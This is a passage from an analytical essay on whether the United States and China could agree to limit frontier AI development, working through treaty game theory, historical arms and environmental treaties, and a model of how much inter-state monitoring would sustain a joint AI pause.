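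The evidence about smuggling is also inconclusive. Anthropic cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers allegedly diverted to China. If the allegations are true, Chinese buyers can secretly obtain large numbers of chips, which would make cheating on an agreement easier. But China never agreed to the American export rules, so the smuggling does not show that it would break its own promises. A trial in which inspectors found deliberately hidden chips would be better evidence that cheating is manageable, as would a smaller agreement that China kept when it could have gained by breaking it. Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the science of verification is still young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

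The slow progress of nuclear coordination during the Cold War supports the claim about time. Leicht also points out that companies must first agree on what pacing means and how to check it, and the government must then support them, but Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

Rapid changes in the two governments' positions would count against this claim, and some have already occurred. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on these talks under President Biden, recalls that China was reluctant at first and that senior Trump officials mocked the idea of AI safety. Both governments then put AI on the agenda. Gewirtz attributes the American change to Anthropic's Mythos model. But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to limits. Someone who thinks time is the main obstacle also has a reason to start negotiating now, unlike someone who thinks limits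 are undesirable.

### What a race could cost both countries

A country could win the AI race and still be worse off than if neither side had raced. According to a May 2026 Carnegie Endowment analysis, people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. An American lead would not protect Americans from an American model that escaped or that terrorists learned to use.

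Belief in a decisive, permanent victory could also cause a war, even if no such victory is possible. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that neither the United States nor China would let the other achieve one unopposed. If either thought its rival was close, it might attack the rival's data centres with cyberweapons or bombs. China might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American chips. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression. Such a lead might do so, but China would have a reason to act before the United States achieved it.

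A lead gives a country some room for restraint, but each pause uses up part of the lead if the rival keeps moving at full speed. Once the lead is gone, the country must either start racing again or persuade the rival to slow down too. Anyone who relies on a lead instead of an agreement must therefore expect researchers to solve the main safety problems before the lead runs out.

### Why a deal is still possible

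The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says in its headline that the two leaders shouldn't be counted out either. It appeared ten days before the September summit. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, but the summit produced no slowdown.

Leicht and Singer think China's refusal probably reflects its rivalry with the United States more than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

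China may not want a limit on training compute for some time. In The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. He says that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect AI to start improving itself soon, and that the government worries more that AI could help people organise against the Communist Party. If Chan is right, export controls may delay the experience with advanced AI that would make China want a limit.

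Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the two presidents could make room for a slowdown just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, without agreeing on rules. The Indian Express considers limits on development unlikely and notification of serious incidents the most feasible kind of cooperation. Declaring training runs would be a bigger commitment than reporting incidents, because each government would have to reveal its plans before anything had gone wrong.

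## Whether joining and strictness can be chosen separately

MIRI wants a very low cap that covers nearly everyone, while Amodei would begin with modest measures among a few willing companies. Economists and political scientists have studied since the early 1990s whether a treaty can be both strict and widely accepted, most of them with pollution in mind. They disagree largely because they assume different things about whether all members must accept the same terms and what happens to a country that stays out.

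### Why a fourth country leaves

No world government can make a country sign a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore looked for stable agreements, in which each member prefers to stay and no outsider prefers to join.

Suppose ten identical countries can each restrain some harmful activity. Every unit of restraint gives every country a benefit of 1, whichever country provides it. A country that restrains by q units loses q²/2, so one more unit would add about q to its loss. A country acting alone stops at one unit, where the added loss reaches its own benefit of 1. If all ten act alone, total restraint is 10 units and each country's net benefit is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

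If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint payoff, each restrains by k because it counts the benefit to all k members. With three members, each restrains by 3 while the seven outsiders still restrain by 1. The total is 9 + 7 = 16, which is 6 more than without the treaty, and each member gets a payoff of 16 − 4.5 = 11.5.

To check that this treaty is stable, suppose one member leaves. The remaining two restrain by only 2 each, the total falls to 12, and the country that left gets 12 − 0.5 = 11.5. That is no more than it would get by staying, so the treaty is stable.

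A treaty with four members would not be stable. Each member would restrain by 4 and get 14, but one that left would get 15.5, because the other three would still restrain by 3 each. In general, a country gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving a treaty with k members, which is positive for every k above 3. All ten countries would be much better off in a treaty together, at 50 each, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed.

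Harstad (2024) derives the same limit of three in *On International Cooperation* and shows that it does not depend on the size of the costs and benefits. If the harm doubles, restraint is worth more to everyone, but members also ask more of each other, so the incentive to leave grows in the same proportion. Greater fear of AI might therefore make a treaty stricter without bringing in more members.

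The exact number depends on the shape of the costs and benefits, and on how far ahead countries look. A country may expect that if it leaves, others will too. In the example, if one country left a treaty of five, one of the remaining four would leave too, and the treaty would shrink to three. The first country would end up with 15.5 instead of 17.5, so it would stay. Harstad reports that countries with this much foresight can sustain treaties of 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 members, but not the sizes in between.

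### Asking for less

The members could also agree to do less than is best for them jointly. If each restrains by k/2 instead of k, six countries stay, and total restraint rises by 12 instead of 6.

| What members ask of each other | Members | Restraint by each | World total | Payoff to a member | Payoff to one that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | – |
| The joint best (k) | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
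| The joint best (k) | 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Half as much (k/2) | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 | 17 |
| Half as much (k/2) | 7 | 3.5 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 21.5 |

In a treaty with six members, a country gets 17.5 if it stays and 17 if it leaves. With seven members, a country does slightly better by leaving, so the treaty stops growing at six.

Members of the six-country treaty restrain by 3 each, the same as members of the three-country treaty. The larger treaty is modest only compared with the 6 units each that would be best for its members. Harstad gives a general rule for this, building on a 2008 paper by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus called *Modesty May Pay*. If members ask for a fraction w of the extra restraint that would be jointly best, the treaty can have up to 1 + 2/w members. For w = ½ the rule gives five members rather than six, because Harstad halves only the restraint beyond what countries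 would do anyway. For w = ¼ it gives nine. In each case every member adds 2 units, so the total improvement grows with the number of members.

Lowering the demands therefore helps until every relevant country has joined. With ten countries, that happens at w = 2/9, and lowering them further would reduce restraint without adding members. The rule also assumes that every unit of restraint is equally useful. If the danger disappears only when every country restrains by 6, both the broad and the narrow treaty fail.

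### A treaty that lapses when a member leaves

Drafters can use a minimum participation clause to try to remove the reward for leaving. Under such a clause, an agreement binds nobody until enough countries have joined. In a strong version, the treaty fixes each member's restraint at d and lapses if any of its k members leaves.

A member then compares its payoff under the treaty with a world that has no treaty at all. With N countries in the world, it prefers the treaty when

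kd + (N − k) − d²/2 ≥ N − ½,

which simplifies to k ≥ (d + 1)/2. A treaty of depth 10 is therefore worth joining with only six members. Each would get 14, compared with 9.5 if the treaty lapsed.

The four outsiders would get 63.5 each, so every country would rather be one of them. Requiring all ten to join solves this problem, because no country can then benefit from the treaty without joining. Each country gets 50 if all ten stay and 9.5 if any one leaves.

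But the threat is hard to believe. If one country left, the other nine could keep restraining by 9 each, and each would get 41.5. If they let the treaty lapse, each would get 32 less. A country that expected them to carry on would leave and get 81.5. Barrett (2002) shows in *Consensus Treaties* that countries will often do better with a treaty that requires full participation, but he has to weaken the usual assumption of rationality somewhat to get this result. Governments might still carry out the threat if the treaty ended automatically and took years to renegotiate.

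In existing treaties, minimum-participation clauses usually govern only when the treaty takes effect. The threat not to proceed without a missing country is easier to carry out at that stage, because waiting another year does less harm than dissolving an arrangement that works. Even so, these clauses give reluctant countries a lot of power. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Several have not, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

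### Different terms for different members

Treaties with many members are often lax because drafters write one standard for everyone. If members vote on a common pollution limit, for instance, each reluctant country that joins tends to make the limit laxer. Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off between participation and strictness comes from assuming a single standard, and disappears once each country can have its own limit.

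His numerical example has five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would each pollute at a level of 1 and the fifth at 2, for a total of 6. If only the first four make a treaty, the country that proposes it pollutes at 0.47 and the other three at 0.33 each. The fifth stays at 2, and the total is 3.47. If all five join, the fifth cuts its pollution only to 1.34. In return, the three members that didn't propose the treaty accept a level of 0.11 each, and the total falls to 2.18. The others value the fifth country's small reduction enough to cut more themselves.

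The fifth country would still rather stay outside while the others cut. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that the treaty fails unless every invited country accepts. He acknowledges that this assumption removes free-riding from the model. His result therefore shows that differences between countries need not make a broad treaty shallow, but it does not show how to prevent free-riding.

Separate terms also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a tradeoff between a single multilateral deal, which gives some countries more than they needed to join, and a set of tailored bilateral deals, which requires much more bargaining. A menu of terms, like the European code of practice from which xAI chose a single chapter, is a compromise between the two.

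The order of negotiations may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states make shallower trade agreements at first because they want such different things. They expect no such trade-off when an existing bloc later makes agreements with others. This gives some support to Amodei's proposal to start with a like-minded group, provided the group does not write terms that countries outside it will never accept.

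### The length of the commitment

A treaty's duration can also influence who joins. Harstad describes a model he built with Marco Battaglini, in which countries negotiate emissions limits but each decide how much to invest in clean energy. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit next time. Countries that foresee this invest little before each round of talks, which is a drawback of short agreements.

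The prospect of a short agreement can hold a large coalition together. If a country that everyone expected to join stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to join. They invest little in the meantime, and the resulting emissions harm the absent country too. If everyone joins, they sign a long agreement and avoid this problem.

The maximum size of a coalition depends on how quickly the cost of investing rises compared with the cost of doing without energy. If countries value next period's payoffs at 90% of today's, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members when the two costs rise equally fast, 9 when the cost of investing rises 20% faster, and only 3 when it rises three times as fast. The result also depends on when countries invest. Harstad cites later work in which the investments come at a different time, short agreements have no special disadvantage, and the coalition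 is small again.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2022), in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, find that a coalition can start small and grow large if its members cooperate only partially. In their model, though, broad and shallow agreements are short-lived, while narrow and deep ones last.

For compute, these models imply that the first agreement should be short if an important country is missing, and that a longer one should follow once it joins. MIRI's draft has no fixed end and strongly discourages withdrawal, which suits a coalition that already includes every important country. A long treaty without China would commit the United States to restraint while giving China little reason to join soon.

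### Penalties for staying out

Members can penalize countries that stay out, rather than make membership less burdensome. In the ten-country example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty, so a larger penalty would keep all ten in at the strictest level. Members would no longer have to choose between broad participation and strictness, if they could impose such a penalty and were willing to accept their own losses from it.

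Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applies this to carbon emissions. Club members would each set a minimum price on carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a club, he calculates, countries that differ only in size would separately choose carbon prices averaging about 12% of the price that would be best for the world. He finds no stable coalition without penalties that does much more than this. With a fairly low tariff, many countries would join a club with a price of up to $50 a ton.

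Tariffs can put only limited pressure on countries to join, however, because a country cannot lose more than it gains from trade. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2024) models a climate club whose designer chooses the carbon tax, the tariff and the members together. The best club in the model has a tax of $110 a ton and a 50% tariff on outsiders. The best tax would be $130 if free-riding were impossible, so the designer lowers it by $20 to attract some countries. The club still leaves out several fossil fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, because they would join only if the tax were very low.

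However, Bourany finds that when members put tariffs specifically on the oil and gas that holdouts sell, every country joins and the tax can be higher. Retaliation gives countries more reason to leave a club with a high tax and moderate tariffs, but it can also help a large enough club, which can threaten a trade war too damaging for outsiders to risk.

Withholding advanced chips is an unusually good penalty of this kind. A tariff only makes an outsider poorer, while withholding chips also limits the training that worries members. This is the strength of Belfield's plan to sell chips only to countries that regulate their developers. But the penalty is weakest against China, the most important outsider, because it is developing its own chips.

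### What compliance and ratification records leave out

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone punishing violations. Some scholars conclude that enforcement matters little and that violations mostly come from vague wording or limited administrative capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to write. They compare judging treaties by compliance rates to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

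In one example, two countries both charge tariffs of 100%. A country that breaks an agreement to cut tariffs gains until the other raises its own. To sustain a cut of 5%, each must threaten to punish cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to punish forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that are unwilling to threaten long punishments can therefore agree only to small cuts, which they will then keep.

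The history of arms control partly fits this argument. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and countries seriously violated it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, but they suspect that the cuts reflected the collapse of Soviet power more than the treaties.

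Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, are more hopeful. They compared the designs of 211 global environmental treaties with the number of countries that had ratified each by 2006, adjusting for how long each treaty had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications, while provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications, and those with financial or technical help for all members had 79% more. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as those that offered none.

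These results suggest that a government afraid of losing members should worry more about the numerical limit than about inspections, and should offer help. But inspecting a country's wetlands is very different from inspecting its military data centres. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had each feature, and they acknowledge that most of the enforcement provisions may have been largely nominal. They also studied only treaties that governments had succeeded in negotiating, so they probably underestimate how much strict terms deter countries.

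The study's data don't explain why the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not. The two treaties have identical entries for every feature in the study. The study predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto, but the predictions differ only because Montreal is about ten years older.

### Five treaties

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments outside a country could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. To settle the dispute, the three countries left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could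 detect from a distance.

The three governments accepted a narrower treaty so that both superpowers would join. The treaty had depth in one respect, because the superpowers stopped the atmospheric tests that had been spreading radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the development of weapons, since both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still useful without them, because each test avoided meant less fallout whatever other countries did.

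The Non-Proliferation Treaty became nearly universal by having two sets of terms, much as Gilligan would predict. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons and promised only to negotiate towards disarmament. All the others had to forgo nuclear weapons, and got help with civilian nuclear energy. The treaty could take effect only once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it, which happened in 1970.

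Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no plans for nuclear weapons, so their compliance is little evidence of the treaty's depth, as Downs and colleagues would point out. The treaty was deep for the few states that could have built the weapons and were tempted to. Some of those states gave up the option, but others never joined, so the treaty was weakest among the states that would have had to give up the most.

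The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that became both broad and strict. According to Gilligan, it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of CFCs, chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Its entry clause required both a minimum number of signatures and members with at least two-thirds of world consumption. Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and later received help from a fund to pay for substitutes.

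The protocol probably required fairly little change at first and more once substitutes were available and most producers had joined. In 1996, Downs and colleagues questioned its early effect, citing research which found that it mostly formalised cuts that producers were already prepared to make, and noting that most of the reductions came before ratification. By that year, however, members had begun to replace the original target of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out. Training compute has no comparable substitute. Better algorithms come closest, but they would make a cap less effective.

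The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave each industrial country its own target rather than the single standard that Gilligan blames for shallow treaties. Still, only 37 countries took on binding targets, the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found its target too expensive. Kyoto had no trade penalty for outsiders, and different targets alone did not overcome free-riding.

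The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until industrial countries with 55% of that group's emissions had ratified it. Once the United States refused, the others could not reach this share without Russia. This gave Russia great bargaining power, and the protocol did not take effect until 2005.

The 2015 Paris Agreement let each country set its own non-binding climate target. Nearly every country joined, and the agreement took effect in less than a year. *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* (Barrett 2015) asks whether consensus among 195 states was a breakthrough or was possible only because the agreement required so little.

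Harstad's more favorable interpretation is that as more countries became large emitters, bringing them in became more valuable, so a broad, modest agreement could achieve more than a narrow, strict one. The formula for modest treaties supports this only if countries that set their own targets do more than they would have done anyway. Low demands also did not guarantee membership, since the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice.

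### Where compute is different

These theories mostly concern problems with many countries and gradual harm, while compute has far fewer important parties. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters. For the largest training runs, the United States and China might be enough to begin with. In the example, two countries can sustain a treaty at the depth that is best for both, because neither gains by leaving it. If five equal powers mattered, only three would stay in the most ambitious treaty, but all five would stay in one that required half as much extra restraint.

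The number of countries that matter to an agreement depends on its cap, because many more countries can break a low cap than a high one. A stricter cap therefore needs more members, or more power over outsiders, to achieve the same coverage. Carbon treaties have no close equivalent, since a country's emissions do not become more important when others agree to cut more. A government that wants a very low cap cannot choose the membership separately, even if every country would accept any terms.

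A single cap would also burden the United States much more than a country that trains only small models. Gilligan's solution would be to give each country its own limit. That is dangerous for compute, because the country with the highest limit could train the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. It would also leave another country permanently in second place, which China has little reason to accept. Members could more safely vary other terms by country, such as payments, access to chips, inspection costs and the right to vote on changes.

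The unequal distribution of compute also affects the clause that sets when the treaty enters into force. If the clause only counted countries, the treaty could start without those that hold most of the compute, which was a weakness of the early draft by Miotti and Wasil. A rule modeled on the Montreal Protocol, requiring ratification by countries with two-thirds of the world's AI compute, would not be much better, because American companies hold so much that the United States could probably meet the requirement alone. The clause would have to name the United States and China, as the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty named their essential members. Either country could then block the treaty by refusing to ratify.

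The biggest difference from climate agreements is that one country might undo the benefit of an AI agreement for all. Emissions cuts by nine countries still reduce warming if a tenth makes none, but if nine countries avoid building an uncontrollable AI system and a tenth builds one, the nine may have gained only a delay. This makes full participation more important, but can also make it easier to sustain.

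Suppose five countries could each build such a system. Avoiding it is worth 10 to each of them, staying under the cap costs each 4, and the cap works only if all five comply. If they do, each gains 6. A country that leaves saves 4 but loses 10, so it has no reason to free-ride. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later article by Barrett, states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to enforce cooperation. If everyone believed in a clear danger threshold, a compute treaty would mostly be a coordination problem.

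The threat to let the treaty lapse also becomes believable. If one of the five leaves, the others get −4 by continuing to restrain themselves and 0 by stopping, so they have no reason to continue, unlike the nine countries in the earlier example. A minimum participation clause may therefore suit compute better than carbon, at least for countries whose departure would defeat the treaty's purpose. Nobody would expect the United States and China to resume racing because a small country with few chips had left, so they would have to deal with that country by other means, such as the chip controls and threats of force in MIRI's draft.

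This fairly hopeful result depends on all five countries seeing the danger the same way. If one of them thinks avoiding the system is worth only 3, it loses 1 by joining and will refuse, which makes the treaty useless to everyone. The other four would gain 24 between them from its participation, so they could easily afford to pay it a little more than 1. A payment would be much harder to arrange if the sceptic were a superpower that expected to win the race and dominate the others.

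The result also depends on a clear danger threshold, and nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. A government might think that training a slightly larger model would add only a little risk, mostly to other countries. Each extra unit of restraint then has a small benefit shared by everyone, as in Barrett's theory, and free-riding becomes attractive again. Uncertainty about the threshold would also weaken the threat to let the treaty lapse, because the remaining members would still get some safety from restraint.

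Even with a clear line, a country might leave if it expected to gain a lead before the others responded. If a temporary lead were worth 8 to it after allowing for the danger, it would prefer that to the 6 it gets as a member. The others could remove that temptation by resuming training at once, but only if they noticed in time that it had left.

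## How much monitoring keeps two rivals in a pause, and for how long

A country that secretly breaks a pause gains only if it pulls ahead before its rival notices and resumes AI development. The time the rival has to notice and resume is the response window. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring would keep two countries in a pause as this window shrinks. He has in mind a pause like Plan A's from 2035 to 2040, in which both countries stop improving AI but continue safety research. For about 19 months in his main example, both countries would rather keep the pause than race.

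### Why a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead

If the leader is six months ahead and stops, the follower will take more than six months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own research.

Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower advances by 1 unit a month, 0.8 from learning and 0.2 from its own research. If learning is proportional to the gap, it contributes only 0.4 a month once the gap has fallen to 3, and almost nothing near the end. In general, if own research closes a units a month and learning closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, a follower that starts G units behind catches up in

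T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Here δ is 0.8/6 and a is 0.2, so the follower needs about 12 months, twice the original lead.

Gan took the 12-month figure from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* rather than measuring it himself. That report puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Working backwards from a six-month lead, Gan infers that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one.

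### What a leader can gain by slowing down alone

The leader can use some of this time without any agreement. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader stops for 12 months and does safety research instead.

These figures use the AI Futures Project's illustrative guess that a single country developing AI at full speed would run a 75% risk. They also assume that the first country to build AI better than the top human experts in every field ends the danger from its rival's program. If the rival's program continues, the leader's pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%.

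A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. To stay ahead indefinitely, it has to progress at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's scenario takes only about 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead narrows the gap, so if the leader later wanted to stop, it could do so for less time.

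The timing of the slowdown also matters. Gan tested a rule under which researchers could use only older AI models, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. The risk from the leader's program alone fell from 75% to 68%, but with the follower still racing, the world's total risk rose from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, which lets the follower get close when AI is most dangerous. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, spread the delay more evenly and cut the total risk to 41%.

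The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, because more capable AI can help more with safety research. Gan's results suggest that a late slowdown is much safer if the rival also slows down.

Governments can also lengthen the follower's catch-up time. Gan represents better protection of algorithms by halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, which raises the time from 12 months to 14.9. He represents restrictions on hardware by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which raises it from 12 months to 13.3. Preventing theft and distillation might therefore gain more time than chip controls, though he does not compare how difficult or costly they would be.

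### How much monitoring both countries would accept

If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27%, only slightly below the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, since the leader can't stop alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

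Each country still has a reason to cheat. Gan models this as a game in which survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What a country does | Calculation | Worth to that country |
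|---|---|---|
| Pauses while its rival also pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances and gets no answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races against its rival | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem among companies. When the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did, but imperfect monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the others will give up first.

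In Gan's game, inspectors discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find the advance in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

For cheating to yield no more than the 2.5 from cooperating, e^(−mw) must be at most 1.5/2.2, so m must be at least 0.383/w. The threat to restart racing is believable because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

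Monitoring also costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing before this cost, so neither country will agree to more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if

0.383/w ≤ 1.5/27,

which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover cheating and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. That chance is a sufficient deterrent because a country that gets caught loses 1.5, while one that escapes gains only 0.7.

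### Why the agreement runs out of time

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more hardware to close the same gap.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Worth of the pause after paying for monitoring |
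|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, no level of monitoring can both deter cheating and leave each country at least as well off as it would be by racing. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing.

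The two governments might not notice the change, because neither country's best model has improved and the gap between them is the same. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

The faster compute grows, the sooner the agreement fails. If compute doubled every three months, the last workable date would be month 10.9. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, the window in Gan's equations would stop shrinking. A rule that only restricts training therefore does not solve the problem, while a limit on new chips would address it. Such a limit would also leave both countries with less hardware to resume the race if the deal ended.

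### What would change the date

Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as Gan's example allows. The table shows how other assumptions would change the date.

| Assumption | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
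| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower does about twice as much of its own research | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

In Gan's example, a 36-month pause would probably last to the end if monitoring cost half as much, because countries could buy more monitoring before its cost outweighed the benefits of the pause. After month 31.8, the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

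The agreement could also require both countries to do equally good safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of a catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable. It proposes that companies publish their code and results, so that any company that used its safety budget to improve its models would also help its competitors.

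A follower with more compute is harder to deter, because its research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. One with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least start the pause.

The row with a last date of month 8.0 may be closer to the real situation than the main example. China has about a sixteenth of the American compute, so by Gan's square-root rule it could do research about a quarter as fast as the United States. The follower's own research is 27% as fast as the leader's in that row and 13% as fast in the main example. This comparison is rough because it ignores how each country divides its compute among companies and uses, but it suggests that the United States would have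 less time than Gan's main result implies.

If the two countries are equal in capability and compute, neither has a lead to protect, and a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. An agreement can then work only if a country needs a long head start to gain a decisive advantage. If it needs a 12-month head start, the pause can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the pause can't start.

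The last date also depends on each country's chances in a race. If the leader expected to get 55% of the control in an open race rather than 50%, the last date would fall to month 10.8, because the follower would expect less from a shared outcome and have more reason to try to win everything by cheating.

### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and nobody has measured either. The result that more compute shortens the response window is much more reliable than any specific estimate in months. He also treats a temporary lead as a decisive advantage. In his scenario, if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the follower would overtake the leader's paused model. But the leader would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts, so a government that cared only about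 who finished first would have less to fear from cheating.

Enough monitoring makes a stable pause possible, but each government also needs to expect the other to keep it. Even with that monitoring, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

Deterrence also gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% at the start of the pause would require 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum. That would cost each country 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. People who think a single successful secret advance could lead to human extinction would therefore need monitoring to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

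The game's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspections expose. Suppose that exposure lowers each country's payoff by another 0.5, regardless of how often inspectors find anything. Cooperation then leaves only 1.0 to cover monitoring, the necessary window rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement fails shortly before month 6. Friedman's objection that China may value its sovereignty more than an equal deal could therefore matter as much as the technical quality of inspections.

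### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Inspectors who check for cheating may also reveal how capable each country's AI is. This information does no harm in Gan's game, but *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that it could if the countries are racing without an agreement.

In the model, two countries each choose how much performance to give up for safety. A country's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a country has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and an 88% chance when it is 20. The countries compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both reduce safety if they learn that they are close.

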